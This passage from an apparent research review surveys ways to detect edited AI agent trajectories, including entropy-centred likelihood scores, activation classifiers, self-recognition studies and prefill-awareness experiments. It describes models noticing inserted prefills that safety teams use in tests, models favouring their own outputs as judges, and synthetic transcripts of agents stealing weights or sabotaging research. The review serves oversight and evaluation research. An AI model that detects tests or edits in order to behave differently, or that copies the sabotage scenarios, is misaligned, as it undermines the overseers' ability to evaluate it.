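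The full score, action graph similarity, averages this agreement with two other measures. One compares patterns in the order of actions, such as how often an agent looks something up before changing it or retries after an error. The other compares how the agents reuse the outputs of earlier calls.

To check that the score responds to authorship, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 200 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The student's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A standard graph comparison, which ignores the difference between mandatory and optional tools, showed similarity rising by 0.23 for Claude and 0.20 for DeepSeek because the student had become better at the tasks overall. The test covers only one teacher and one student, but it suggests that an agent's optional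 choices carry information about who wrote the run, and that fine-tuning passes those choices on. An editor could therefore leave traces in the tool calls even after the prose has been cleaned up.

Safety edits make this method harder to apply. A careless agent often completes its task without checking anything first, so the method counts a safety check as optional. Every safety correction would therefore raise the measure of how often the agent looks before making a change, whether an editor or the agent itself wrote the correction. Comparing edited runs only with the agent's own safe runs would remove most of this effect.

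### A centred score for token probabilities

The methods so far use only the text and the tool calls. A developer with access to the agent's model can also run it over the record to get the probability it gives each recorded token. The obvious score is the log-likelihood, log p(x), where x is the token and p is the model's distribution at that position. Low values suggest another author, but they also occur wherever the model is uncertain.

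Suppose the model gives the recorded word a probability of 0.1 at two positions, so its log-likelihood is −2.30 at both. At the first, the model also gives nine other words a probability of 0.1 each, so any word it wrote there would have had the same low probability. At the second, it gives a single alternative a probability of 0.9, so the recorded word is a surprise.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, correct for this as part of what they call Distribution Discriminant Theory. The correction uses the entropy:

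H(p) = −∑ᵥ p(v) log p(v)

When the model samples a token itself, the log-likelihood of that token is −H(p) on average. This average changes from one position to the next. Adding the entropy back makes it zero everywhere, which gives the centred log-likelihood:

φ = log p(x) + H(p)

For the two positions above, the calculation is:

| | Ten words at 0.1 each | One word at 0.9, the recorded word at 0.1 |
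|---|---|---|
| log p(x) | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| H(p) | 10 × 0.1 × 2.30 = 2.30 | 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 |
| φ | 0 | −1.98 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that no correction of this type works better than the entropy. They consider every score of the form log p(x) + C(p), where C can be any function of the model's distribution p. For each score, they square the gap between its average on the model's own text and its average on other text, then divide by its variance on the model's own text. This ratio is highest when C is the entropy.

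At a given position, C(p) adds the same amount whoever wrote the token, so it cancels out of the gap and can affect only the variance. The variance has two parts. The first is the variation of log p(x) around its average at each position, which C cannot change. The second is the variation across positions of the average after C is added, C(p) − H(p), which is zero when C equals H.

A single token is weak evidence, so the scores are added up over many tokens. Over 100 positions like the one in the right-hand column, where the likely word scores +0.22 and the unlikely word −1.98, the agent would choose the unlikely word about ten times, and its total would be close to zero. An editor who chose it 30 times would score 70 × 0.22 − 30 × 1.98, or about −44. Zhang and colleagues derive an error bound that puts the chance of the agent's own text scoring −30 or lower at under one in 1,000.

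Their formula for another author's average score needs a correction. They give it as −KL(q‖p), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the author's probabilities q depart from the model's. Working from the definition of φ gives a longer expression:

average φ = H(p) − H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The true average per token equals −KL(q‖p) only if the author and the model have the same entropy. For the editor who chooses the unlikely word 30% of the time, −KL(q‖p) is −0.15 per token, but the true average is −0.44. An editor who always chose the likely word would score +0.22 per token, so a test that flags only negative totals would miss text that is too typical of the agent. The total for an agent's own text also drifts upwards if the agent samples at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, unless the developer calculates p and H at the same temperature.

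In tests on several models, Zhang and colleagues found that the total separated the answers in training datasets from the models' own answers. Most tokens had similar scores in both, and the difference came from a few outliers, which they associate with conjunctions and transitional words, where style can vary. They also gave models the correct answer to a question and asked them to write it out in their own style. The results could look like the model's own writing to a person but still differed from it statistically. Yin and colleagues' agent may leave the same kind of trace when it repairs its own runs after reading the failed attempt.

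In a safety edit, some of the outliers come from the correction itself. For example, a single token might decide between deleting the volume, with 95% probability, and running the read-only query, with 5%. If the record contains the query, that token scores about −2.8. Leaving the tool call out of the total gives a better measure of the wording.

### Entropy on a model's own text

The centred log-likelihood measures how well a recorded token fits the model's prediction. Models also predict the next token more confidently after their own text than after someone else's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?". They then placed each answer in the assistant's turn of a chat and measured every model's average entropy as it processed the text. The models were the chat-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B,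 Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B.

Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This result depends on the match between the model that wrote an answer and the model reading it. If Llama's answers were easier to predict in general, the other four models would also have had their lowest entropy on them. Llama's base version, before chat training, had nearly the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on the other models' answers.

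The entropy gap between a model's own text and other text depends heavily on which texts are compared. G. and Lindsey state in their abstract that entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text. In their most extreme example, Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms) on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. But web pages also differ from chat replies in subject and format. Comparing answers to the same questions is fairer, and in that comparison the gap grew with model size, from roughly zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Each size class had two or three models from different developers, so training methods may account for part of the trend.

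OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, has public checkpoints from each stage of its training, and G. and Lindsey used them to find when the gap between a model's entropy on its own text and on other models' text appears. The base model had no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. When the same text appeared in the user's turn or without any chat format, its entropy was higher than on other models' text. After the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the gap appeared in all three formats. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened it. The gap first appeared in stages that used off-policy data, so a model does not need to train on its own output to develop it.

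Part of the explanation lies in how surprising the preceding tokens were. The surprise of a token is S = −log p(x), so S − H, the surprise beyond what the model expected, is the centred log-likelihood with its sign reversed. G. and Lindsey took fixed contexts, added one token to each, and measured how the entropy changed at the next position. They tried tokens that ranged from the model's first choice to unlikely ones, and fitted a straight line:

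ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar in chats and on web pages. The intercept β was close to zero on web pages but strongly negative in chats, so in a chat, entropy falls after a token whose surprise is about equal to its expected value. Entropy rises after a token that is much more surprising than expected. The unlikely word in the worked example has an excess surprise of 1.98, six times the entropy at its position.

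G. and Lindsey also found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to surprise. Pushing the activations along it raised the entropy of the output, which is evidence that surprise causes higher entropy rather than merely correlating with it. If this holds for agents, an editor's odd phrase at step 3 would leave a trace in the model's predictions for later text, even text the agent wrote itself.

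One further experiment put an unexpected opening into the model's reply. After the request "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", for instance, the reply began with "Haggis is", and the model continued from there. The researchers compared its entropy over the next few hundred tokens with its entropy when the request had asked about haggis. Their paper contradicts itself on the result. The caption of the relevant figure reports higher entropy after the open request in all eight subjects tested, while a sentence in the main text reports the opposite. The section's heading and the paper's discussion agree with the caption, so the sentence is probably a slip. (When asked, the model could also report that someone else had written its opening, apparently through a different internal mechanism.)

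G. and Lindsey did not test agents, and they note that an agent's own text alternates with large amounts of text from other sources, such as tool outputs and files. In the database run, the script's error message and the provider's reply are off-policy whether or not anyone has edited the record. Both may change the entropy more than an editor's phrase does. A fair test would compare edited and unedited steps that follow the same tool outputs.

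### Classifiers on internal activations

The activations contain more information than the output probabilities, and a simple classifier can use it. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) asked four small models to summarise 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They ran the model's summaries and the BBC's own human-written ones through the model, averaged the activations of a middle layer over all tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the averages to tell the two kinds of summary apart.

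The baseline was perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Perplexity is the raw log-likelihood in another form, with no correction for entropy. The table gives the AUROC of both methods. In the columns marked "with prompt", the model also had the article and the instruction to summarise it.

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
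|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

Without the prompt, perplexity was no better than chance for the Llama models and worse than chance for Ministral, because the human summaries were usually more predictable for Ministral. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral may have been trained on the BBC texts. Detection from activations worked almost as well without the prompt.

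For a trajectory, however, the developer nearly always has the prefix, so the relevant columns are those with the prompt, where perplexity did almost as well as the classifier. Unlike the classifier, perplexity also needs no labelled training examples. The centred log-likelihood would be a stronger baseline than perplexity, especially without the prompt, but Ardoin and colleagues did not include it.

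Telling a model from a BBC journalist is also easier than telling an agent from an editor that is itself a model. A second experiment by Ardoin and colleagues is closer to the harder case. They ran two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and added a different random vector to each copy's activations while it wrote. A small neural network that received only the activations identified which copy had written each text, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 99.1%. Activations can therefore distinguish two authors with identical weights, at least when researchers have introduced a difference between them. The difference between an agent and the same agent given a repair prompt may be smaller.

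Averaging over a whole text can also hide an edit, because one edited step in a long run would barely change the average. The developer could instead compute a separate average for each step.

The experiment closest to trajectory editing is a control that G. and Lindsey ran on multi-turn conversations. They replaced the assistant's turns with turns written by a smaller Qwen model, without changing the chat format or the model reading the text. The directions in which the activations encoded surprise and entropy were almost at right angles in the original and the altered conversations. These directions are averages over many tokens, so the result does not show how accurately a detector could flag a single replaced turn.

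## Can language models recognise text they wrote?

A classifier can use a model's activations to separate the model's own text from other text, but it needs labelled examples to learn from. A simpler method is for a developer to paste a finished text into a message and ask the model, "Did you write this?" The model has no record of writing it, so it can only answer correctly by using features of the text. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise its own text self-recognition.

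Researchers test whether a model can recognise its own text in two formats. In the paired format, the model sees two texts and has to pick the one it wrote, so guessing is right half the time. In the single format, it sees one text and answers yes or no to whether it wrote it.

### The first experiments

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used both formats. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles, then tested each model on its own summaries against those by the other two models and by people. GPT-4 scored 73.5%, where chance was 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged each model's confidence over both orders.

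The same models tended to rate their own summaries above other authors' summaries, a bias known as self-preference. This bias matters for edited trajectories because a developer may ask the agent's own model to choose among proposed repairs. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%, and found that self-preference rose in line with recognition. In another test, they put false author labels on the summaries. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own.

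*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. Each model wrote "security questions" whose answers were meant to help it identify itself later. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each then had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five options, so guessing at random would succeed 50%, 33% or 20% of the time.

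Asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to pick, and their order of preference resembled public capability rankings, except for GPT-4. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked which answer was better. The models seem to have chosen the best answer and said it was theirs. A strong model that does this will score well against weaker ones without recognising its own text.

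This could explain why Llama 2 failed to tell its own summaries from those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the earlier study. It fits GPT-4's results less well, because GPT-4 was no better at telling its own summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's.

### A direction that controls authorship claims

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studied a single model in more detail. The model summarised articles in three datasets and continued the opening of a text in a fourth. When shown pairs of texts, where chance was 50%, it could distinguish its own summaries from other models' summaries in all three summary datasets. But its texts were often longer, and it was using length as a cue. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, most of its success against other models disappeared, though it could still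 tell its text from human text.

In the single format, the chat model's accuracy against human text ranged from 52.3% to 65.8% across the four datasets. The base model, which had not been through chat training, scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during chat training. The base model did use length in the paired test, but it attributed longer texts to someone else when they were its own.

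The researchers then looked for the source of the chat model's answers. They took 290 pairs of texts that it had judged correctly, recorded its activations just before each answer, and subtracted the average for human text from the average for its own to get a direction in the activations. Adding this direction made the model claim to have written nearly every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly all of them. Removing the direction altogether reduced the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the direction only while the model read a text, and not while it answered, also changed its verdict, even when it had to choose between two texts.

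The direction controls whether the model claims to have written a text, but steering with it doesn't make those claims more accurate. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technical. The direction may therefore measure how closely a text resembles a typical chat reply. If so, the model would tend to deny writing a shell command or an error report that it had written.

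Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, raised models' accuracy by intervening on their output. They first showed three models of about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. Average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. The researchers then used labelled examples to find the directions that best summarised each model's activations, with one set for its own texts and another for a different author's texts. They assigned each new text to the set that captured more of its activation, then pushed the model's output towards the matching answer. Accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%.

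Those figures measure how well the added classifier works. Like Ardoin and colleagues' experiments, they show that activations can contain information about authorship that doesn't appear in a model's answers. The classifier was also worse at distinguishing a model's text from another model's than from a person's. For Qwen3-8B, it was right 99.5% of the time against human text but 65.7% against Llama's.

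### The model that always says "no"

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length, answering yes or no to whether it had written each one. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

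These figures are worse than they look, because the model wrote only one text in ten. The table compares three invented sets of answers about the same 1,000 texts.

| Answers | Own texts judged correctly | Other texts judged correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% | 50% | 18% |
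| Partly able to recognise its own text | 60 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 69% | 65% | 28% |

The model in the last row is the only one whose answers depend on who wrote the text, yet a model that always answers "no" scores 21 points higher on accuracy. Accuracy below 90% therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own text. Bai and colleagues also point to F1 scores below 30% for every model, but the last row shows that a model with a modest ability can score that low too.

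Their evidence of bias is stronger. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never said "yes", while GLM said it for nearly half of all texts and Gemini for most of the long ones. When a model gives the same answer for almost everyone's text, we learn very little about what it can detect. But its probability of saying "yes" might still be higher for its own texts. In their single-format test, Ackerman and Panickssery counted how often "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human one. A general leaning towards "yes" or "no" doesn't affect that measure.

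Bai and colleagues also asked each model to name the author from a list of all ten. Average accuracy was between 10% and 11% at both text lengths, and chance was 10%. For the long texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often associated good prose with these families. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the pattern "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written the text, and "not merely" was most common in Gemini's writing.

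*AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a test that separates finding such clues from knowing whose they are. The model is given one text by a person and one it wrote itself, and must say which author it is. In a separate question, it must match two new texts to the same two authors. It can do this by comparing styles, without working out which style is its own.

### Why the results conflict

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models several versions of the test to find out why earlier studies disagreed. The texts were summaries, chat replies, answers to safety questions, and code. They also measured how accuracy varied with the models' ratings on Arena, a public site where people vote between models' answers.

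In the paired format, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 rating points it had over its rival. Models often scored below chance against stronger rivals. Models that claimed their own text more often also tended to rate it the better of the two more often, as Davidson and colleagues' explanation predicts. In the single format, accuracy rose by only 6 percentage points per 100 rating points, though about half of the difference between the formats comes from how the researchers scored single answers.

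Quality doesn't fully explain the results. The table gives the accuracy that the researchers' statistical fit predicts for a model against an equally rated rival. The single-text scores are balanced accuracies.

| Model | Two texts | One text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |
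| Average, all models with a rating | 60% | 54% |

Qwen appears much better than GPT-4.1 at recognising its own writing when the models are tested on pairs of texts, but the reverse appears true when they are tested on single texts. This may be partly because a pair gives a model twice as much text and lets it compare styles directly.

On average the models still beat chance against equally rated rivals, but this could reflect something other than recognition. St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for length, which had accounted for most of Llama's apparent success against other models. GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of the safety questions, so a refusal was a strong clue that it had written the response.

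The wording of the question also matters. St. Amand and colleagues told the models that half of the single texts were their own, while Bai and colleagues' standard prompt gave no such figure. In one reasoning trace from the second study, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Leaning towards "no" is sensible when only a tenth of the texts are a model's own. But wording can't explain all the failures, since Bai and colleagues saw little improvement when they listed the ten possible authors in the prompt.

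### Familiar text and a model's own text

Models usually assign low perplexity to their own text, so a model could try to identify its own text by low perplexity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct doesn't seem to do this. In the continuation dataset, its own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so a model using this cue would have been almost perfect, but Llama scored 65.8% in the single format. In the paired format, its answers were only weakly related to perplexity, with correlations of at most 0.16. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that explicit verdicts on authorship use a different mechanism from the drop in entropy on a model's own text.

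Familiarity may have more influence on judgements of quality. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the models it tested gave higher ratings to text with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written it. On this account, a model favours its own text because the text is predictable, not because the model wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on only the outputs that each judge found most predictable. On coding tasks the self-preference ratio was still 1.48, where 1 means no bias, but on health questions it was only 1.03.

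Some of the measured bias may come from a judge's uncertainty about the right answer rather than a preference for its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced a judge's own answer with an incorrect answer from another model and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. Uncertainty, which affects the judge's choice whether or not the answer is its own, accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

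A training experiment by St. Amand and colleagues provides the best evidence that claiming authorship of a text can make a model prefer it. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own. When it later ranked answers from many models, it placed Qwen's answers 1.14 positions higher on average than before. In the reverse experiment, a Qwen model trained to claim GPT-OSS 120B's text ranked that text 0.33 positions higher. Which text a model treats as its own can therefore depend on a learned label, and a few hundred training examples are enough to change it.

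### Finding an edit inside a story

In the tests described so far, models judged whole texts. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2025) tested whether models could find an altered passage within a story. One model wrote a story, the same model or another altered a passage, and the first model then had to identify the altered part. Accuracy was consistently above chance across six models and 36,000 stories, but it varied widely between pairs of models, and one model could be good at finding another's edits without the reverse being true. Edits were harder to find in longer stories and when they were near the beginning or end.

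This is much closer to finding a replaced step in a trajectory than picking one summary out of two is. But the model only had to locate an edit, not decide whether there was one. An inserted sentence can also clash with the plot, which any careful reader might notice. To show that authorship helps, a test would have to compare the accuracy of the model that wrote the stories with that of an equally capable model on the same stories.

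### From short texts to trajectories

Most of the texts in these experiments are short, while an agent's run can last dozens of steps. A longer text gives a trained classifier more evidence, but it hasn't reliably helped models that only answer questions. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as texts got longer. Bai and colleagues found the same, although part of the fall in their study came from Gemini's frequent "yes" answers to long texts.

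Tool calls also differ from summaries and chat replies in that they are terse and the software determines much of their format. Code is the closest domain in these experiments, and results on code were erratic. Claude Opus 4.1 did well on single texts in the other three domains but much worse on code. Training a model to recognise its own text in one domain usually helped in the others, but for code it helped less and sometimes hurt.

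The habit of claiming the better text is a particular problem for safety edits. Suppose a developer shows the agent two versions of step 3 in the database run, one with the delete request and one with the read-only query, and asks which it wrote. The agent may choose the query because it is the better action, even though an editor wrote it. The editor's relative strength matters too. In AutoTraj, a larger model repaired runs for a smaller one, so the smaller model might well claim the repairs. A strong agent could reject a weaker editor's work just because it is worse. Control edits would remove the difference in action, but the editor's prose could still be better or worse than the agent's.

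Unbalanced data would also be a problem if the developer asked about each step separately. In a 50-step run with one replaced step, an agent that claims to have written every step is correct on 98% of them, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

An agent may respond to an edit even if it fails such a test, and it may pass without using authorship to decide what to do next. In a related experiment, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) keeps a code patch or agent action fixed, changes who the model is told produced it, and measures the effect on the model's ratings of correctness or risk. Because the model is told who the author is, it doesn't have to recognise its own work.

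The position of the text may matter as much as its style. The recognition experiments described here give the model text to judge, but an agent normally sees its earlier steps in its own turns. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that the internal representations of 13 out of 25 open models distinguish the model's own message from the rest of a conversation. That test counts any text in the model's role as its own message, even if someone else wrote it.

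## Can a model tell that its earlier turns were replaced?

Before each step, an agent's software sends the model the whole transcript so far. Only labels indicate which parts the model wrote, so a developer can put any text into the assistant's turns and the model will continue from there. Researchers call this inserted text a prefill.

Safety teams use prefills to place a model in situations it would seldom reach by itself, such as halfway through an act of sabotage, and watch what it does next. If the model can tell that it didn't write the sabotage, its good behaviour afterwards is weaker evidence that it is safe. An edited trajectory puts the model in a similar position, because an editor wrote some of the steps attributed to it.

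*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models can tell in two ways, detection and resistance. Detection means the model, when asked, says that some of its earlier text was inserted. Resistance means its continuation abandons the position in the inserted text and moves back towards what it would normally say, whether or not it mentions an insertion.

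### The preference benchmark

A model may reject an inserted passage because the passage is harmful, without recognising that someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues therefore built their main test from harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions for which that model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences and an interface that accepts prefills.

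The researchers inserted text in three places. In one version they began the model's reasoning with a few sentences that leaned towards an option and broke off mid-sentence. In another they wrote the first 15 to 30 words of the visible answer, again stopping mid-sentence. In the third they supplied a complete earlier answer and had the user ask for a final choice, so the model started a fresh turn. The closed models don't accept inserted text in their hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the altered reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of reasoning.

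For the main results, the model under test wrote the inserted text itself, following instructions to argue for a given option. That text therefore came from the same weights under a different prompt, much like the repairs in Yin and colleagues' work, where an agent corrects its own failed runs.

After the model replied, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. It had to answer immediately with "me" or "not me". When the altered reasoning argued against Opus 4.5's preference, Opus answered "not me" about 35% of the time. In this benchmark, it never gave that answer about replies it had really written. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered replies (about 35%) and on its own (100%), was 67.6%. It resisted the altered reasoning in 48.6% of cases. It also detected about 35% of altered openings, but only 9% of altered earlier turns.

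Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the altered reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never reported an insertion of any kind. (Each model had its own set of questions, so small differences between models mean little.)

Detection also depends on how the researchers ask. In a comparison of four wordings, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on altered reasoning was 72% with the standard question. It rose to 86% when the question explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for, and to 96% when Opus could reason before answering. Accuracy fell when the question asked only whether Opus had written every word, without mentioning insertion. A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance, but it also made Opus wrongly suspicious. In the test with altered earlier turns, Opus abandoned its own previous answer in 12% of untouched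 conversations, up from 1% without the warning.

### Why noticing and resisting come apart

The table divides Opus 4.5's replies by whether it noticed the insertion and whether it resisted. Wang and colleagues report the two middle rows, and the other two are estimates based on their totals.

| | Altered reasoning | Altered opening | Altered earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed and resisted | 24% | 7% | 5% |
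| Noticed but went along | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Resisted without noticing | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Neither | 40% | 53% | 63% |

When the opening of its response was altered, Opus had to continue a half-finished sentence. It often completed the argument, then said that the opening wasn't its own. When an earlier turn was altered instead, Opus had a new question to answer and could simply give its usual choice. In one example, the inserted answer was a manicured lawn. Opus switched to a wildflower garden and treated the inserted answer as its own mistake, explaining that it had leaned towards "what's conventionally valued".

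To find out what drives each response, the researchers separately varied the position each insertion argued for and its wording. Some insertions argued for the option the model already preferred, and others argued against it. Four outside models also reworded the insertions without changing the argument, and these versions serve as control edits.

For Opus, rewording by another model multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 (the odds ratio), where an event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). If detection had been 20%, for example, it would rise to about 54%. Arguing against Opus's preference multiplied the odds of detection by only 1.7, but it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32. Rewording had little or no effect on resistance once the analysis allowed for differences between questions.

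The same pattern held for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewording had no effect on detection, but an unwelcome position multiplied the odds of detection by 3.7. Style is therefore the main cue for only some models.

The more consistently Opus had chosen an option beforehand, the more often it resisted altered reasoning, but its detection rate hardly changed. On 331 questions about power-seeking and everyday morality, its resistance rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell to 52.7%. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or its own overthinking. A strong preference can evidently lead a model back to its usual answer without the model recognizing that the text was inserted.

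The two responses aren't fully independent, however. For altered reasoning, the table implies that Opus noticed about half the insertions it resisted but only a fifth of those it went along with. One possible reason is that resisting an insertion creates evidence of it. In one case, the inserted reasoning leaned towards saltwater but Opus answered "freshwater", and when asked about tampering, it pointed to the contradiction.

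If the inserted text is a safety edit, the developer may not want the agent to resist it. For example, an agent with a strong habit of deleting volumes could return to the deletion despite an edited, cautious prefix.

### What gives an insertion away

Another Claude model sorted 2,322 of Opus's explanations for answering "not me" by the evidence Opus cited. When the reasoning had been altered, Opus cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mostly the visible reasoning tag, which it rarely produces for casual questions. This is a serious confound, because a real edit to hidden reasoning would leave no such tag. But the untouched replies that Wang and colleagues print for this condition also contain a reasoning tag, and Opus flagged none of the untouched replies under the standard question. Opus may therefore mention the tag without basing its answer on it.

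For altered openings, 77% of the explanations mentioned an unfamiliar voice and 57% mentioned content that Opus wouldn't normally produce. For instance, Opus judged that a stated preference for chewy sweets wasn't its own because it can't taste anything. For altered earlier turns, half the explanations cited a contradiction between the inserted answer and the later one.

Most of these cues disappeared when the researchers gave the model writing the insertions five examples of the tested model's ordinary answers. Opus's detection rates on the three kinds of insertion fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate on altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell less than detection. The same weights wrote the insertions with and without the examples, so the earlier detections depended largely on the style that the writing instructions had produced.

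Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in capital letters but 96% of those in a cute internet dialect full of stutters and invented spellings. It can therefore detect some differences in style, despite its failures on ordinary insertions. Qwen3-coder missed over 95% of even the dialect insertions.

### Misaligned agent transcripts

The agent tests used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something plainly wrong, such as copying out a model's weights or sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism. Wang and colleagues cut each transcript before one of the harmful messages in its last quarter, presented the rest to a model as its own history, and let it take one more turn. They then asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages.

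Opus 4.5's output was "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. Another model wrote all of them, so those answers were correct, but the test had no control. A control would need misaligned transcripts that Opus wrote itself, which the researchers note are hard to obtain. A model that labeled every transcript of serious misconduct "not me", including its own, would score just as well.

Opus's high score also contrasts with its results on the questions about power-seeking and morality, where it resisted the inserted text but seldom recognised it as foreign. Opus had written those short insertions itself, whereas the agent transcripts were long and came from a different model, so they contained more that Opus could recognise as foreign and disavow.

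These answers make it harder for the test to fulfil its main purpose. Newer models usually declined to continue the misconduct. GPT-5.2 declined in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for Claude 3 Haiku. The newer models may have better values, a better grasp of what the user had authorised, or a greater ability to recognise that the history was false. Most models mentioned the earlier misconduct unprompted in fewer than 10% of their continuations. Opus 4.5 mentioned it most often, in about 48%.

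### Ordinary agent runs

A control is easy to get for harmless runs. Six models each worked through 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects. They also took part in agent tasks and chats simulated by Petri, a tool in which another model plays the other side. The researchers then showed each model its own runs and the others' and asked who had written them. When they tested a Claude model, they left out runs by other Claude models.

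The question had four wordings. The first was simply whether the model had generated the messages or someone had inserted them. The second left out any mention of insertion, the third included an instruction to reason first, and the fourth described how prefills work and what signs to look for. The table gives the balanced accuracy of four of the models on the two kinds of agent run.

| Model and runs | Plain question | Insertion not mentioned | Reasoning first | Detailed description |
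|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench | 71.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, simulated tasks | 50.0% | 49.8% | 63.8% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, simulated tasks | 49.3% | 45.7% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
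| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tasks | 66.9% | 49.4% | 56.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2, simulated tasks | 73.0% | 49.9% | 64.0% | 77.7% |

Opus 4.6 rises from near chance on SWE-bench to the highest score in the table when the question describes prefills in detail. Reasoning before answering helps Opus 4.6 but removes nearly all of Opus 4.5's success on the same runs. None of the four wordings is best in every case, so a developer who reported only the highest of the four scores would overstate what the model can do, and one who tried a single wording could miss the ability altogether.

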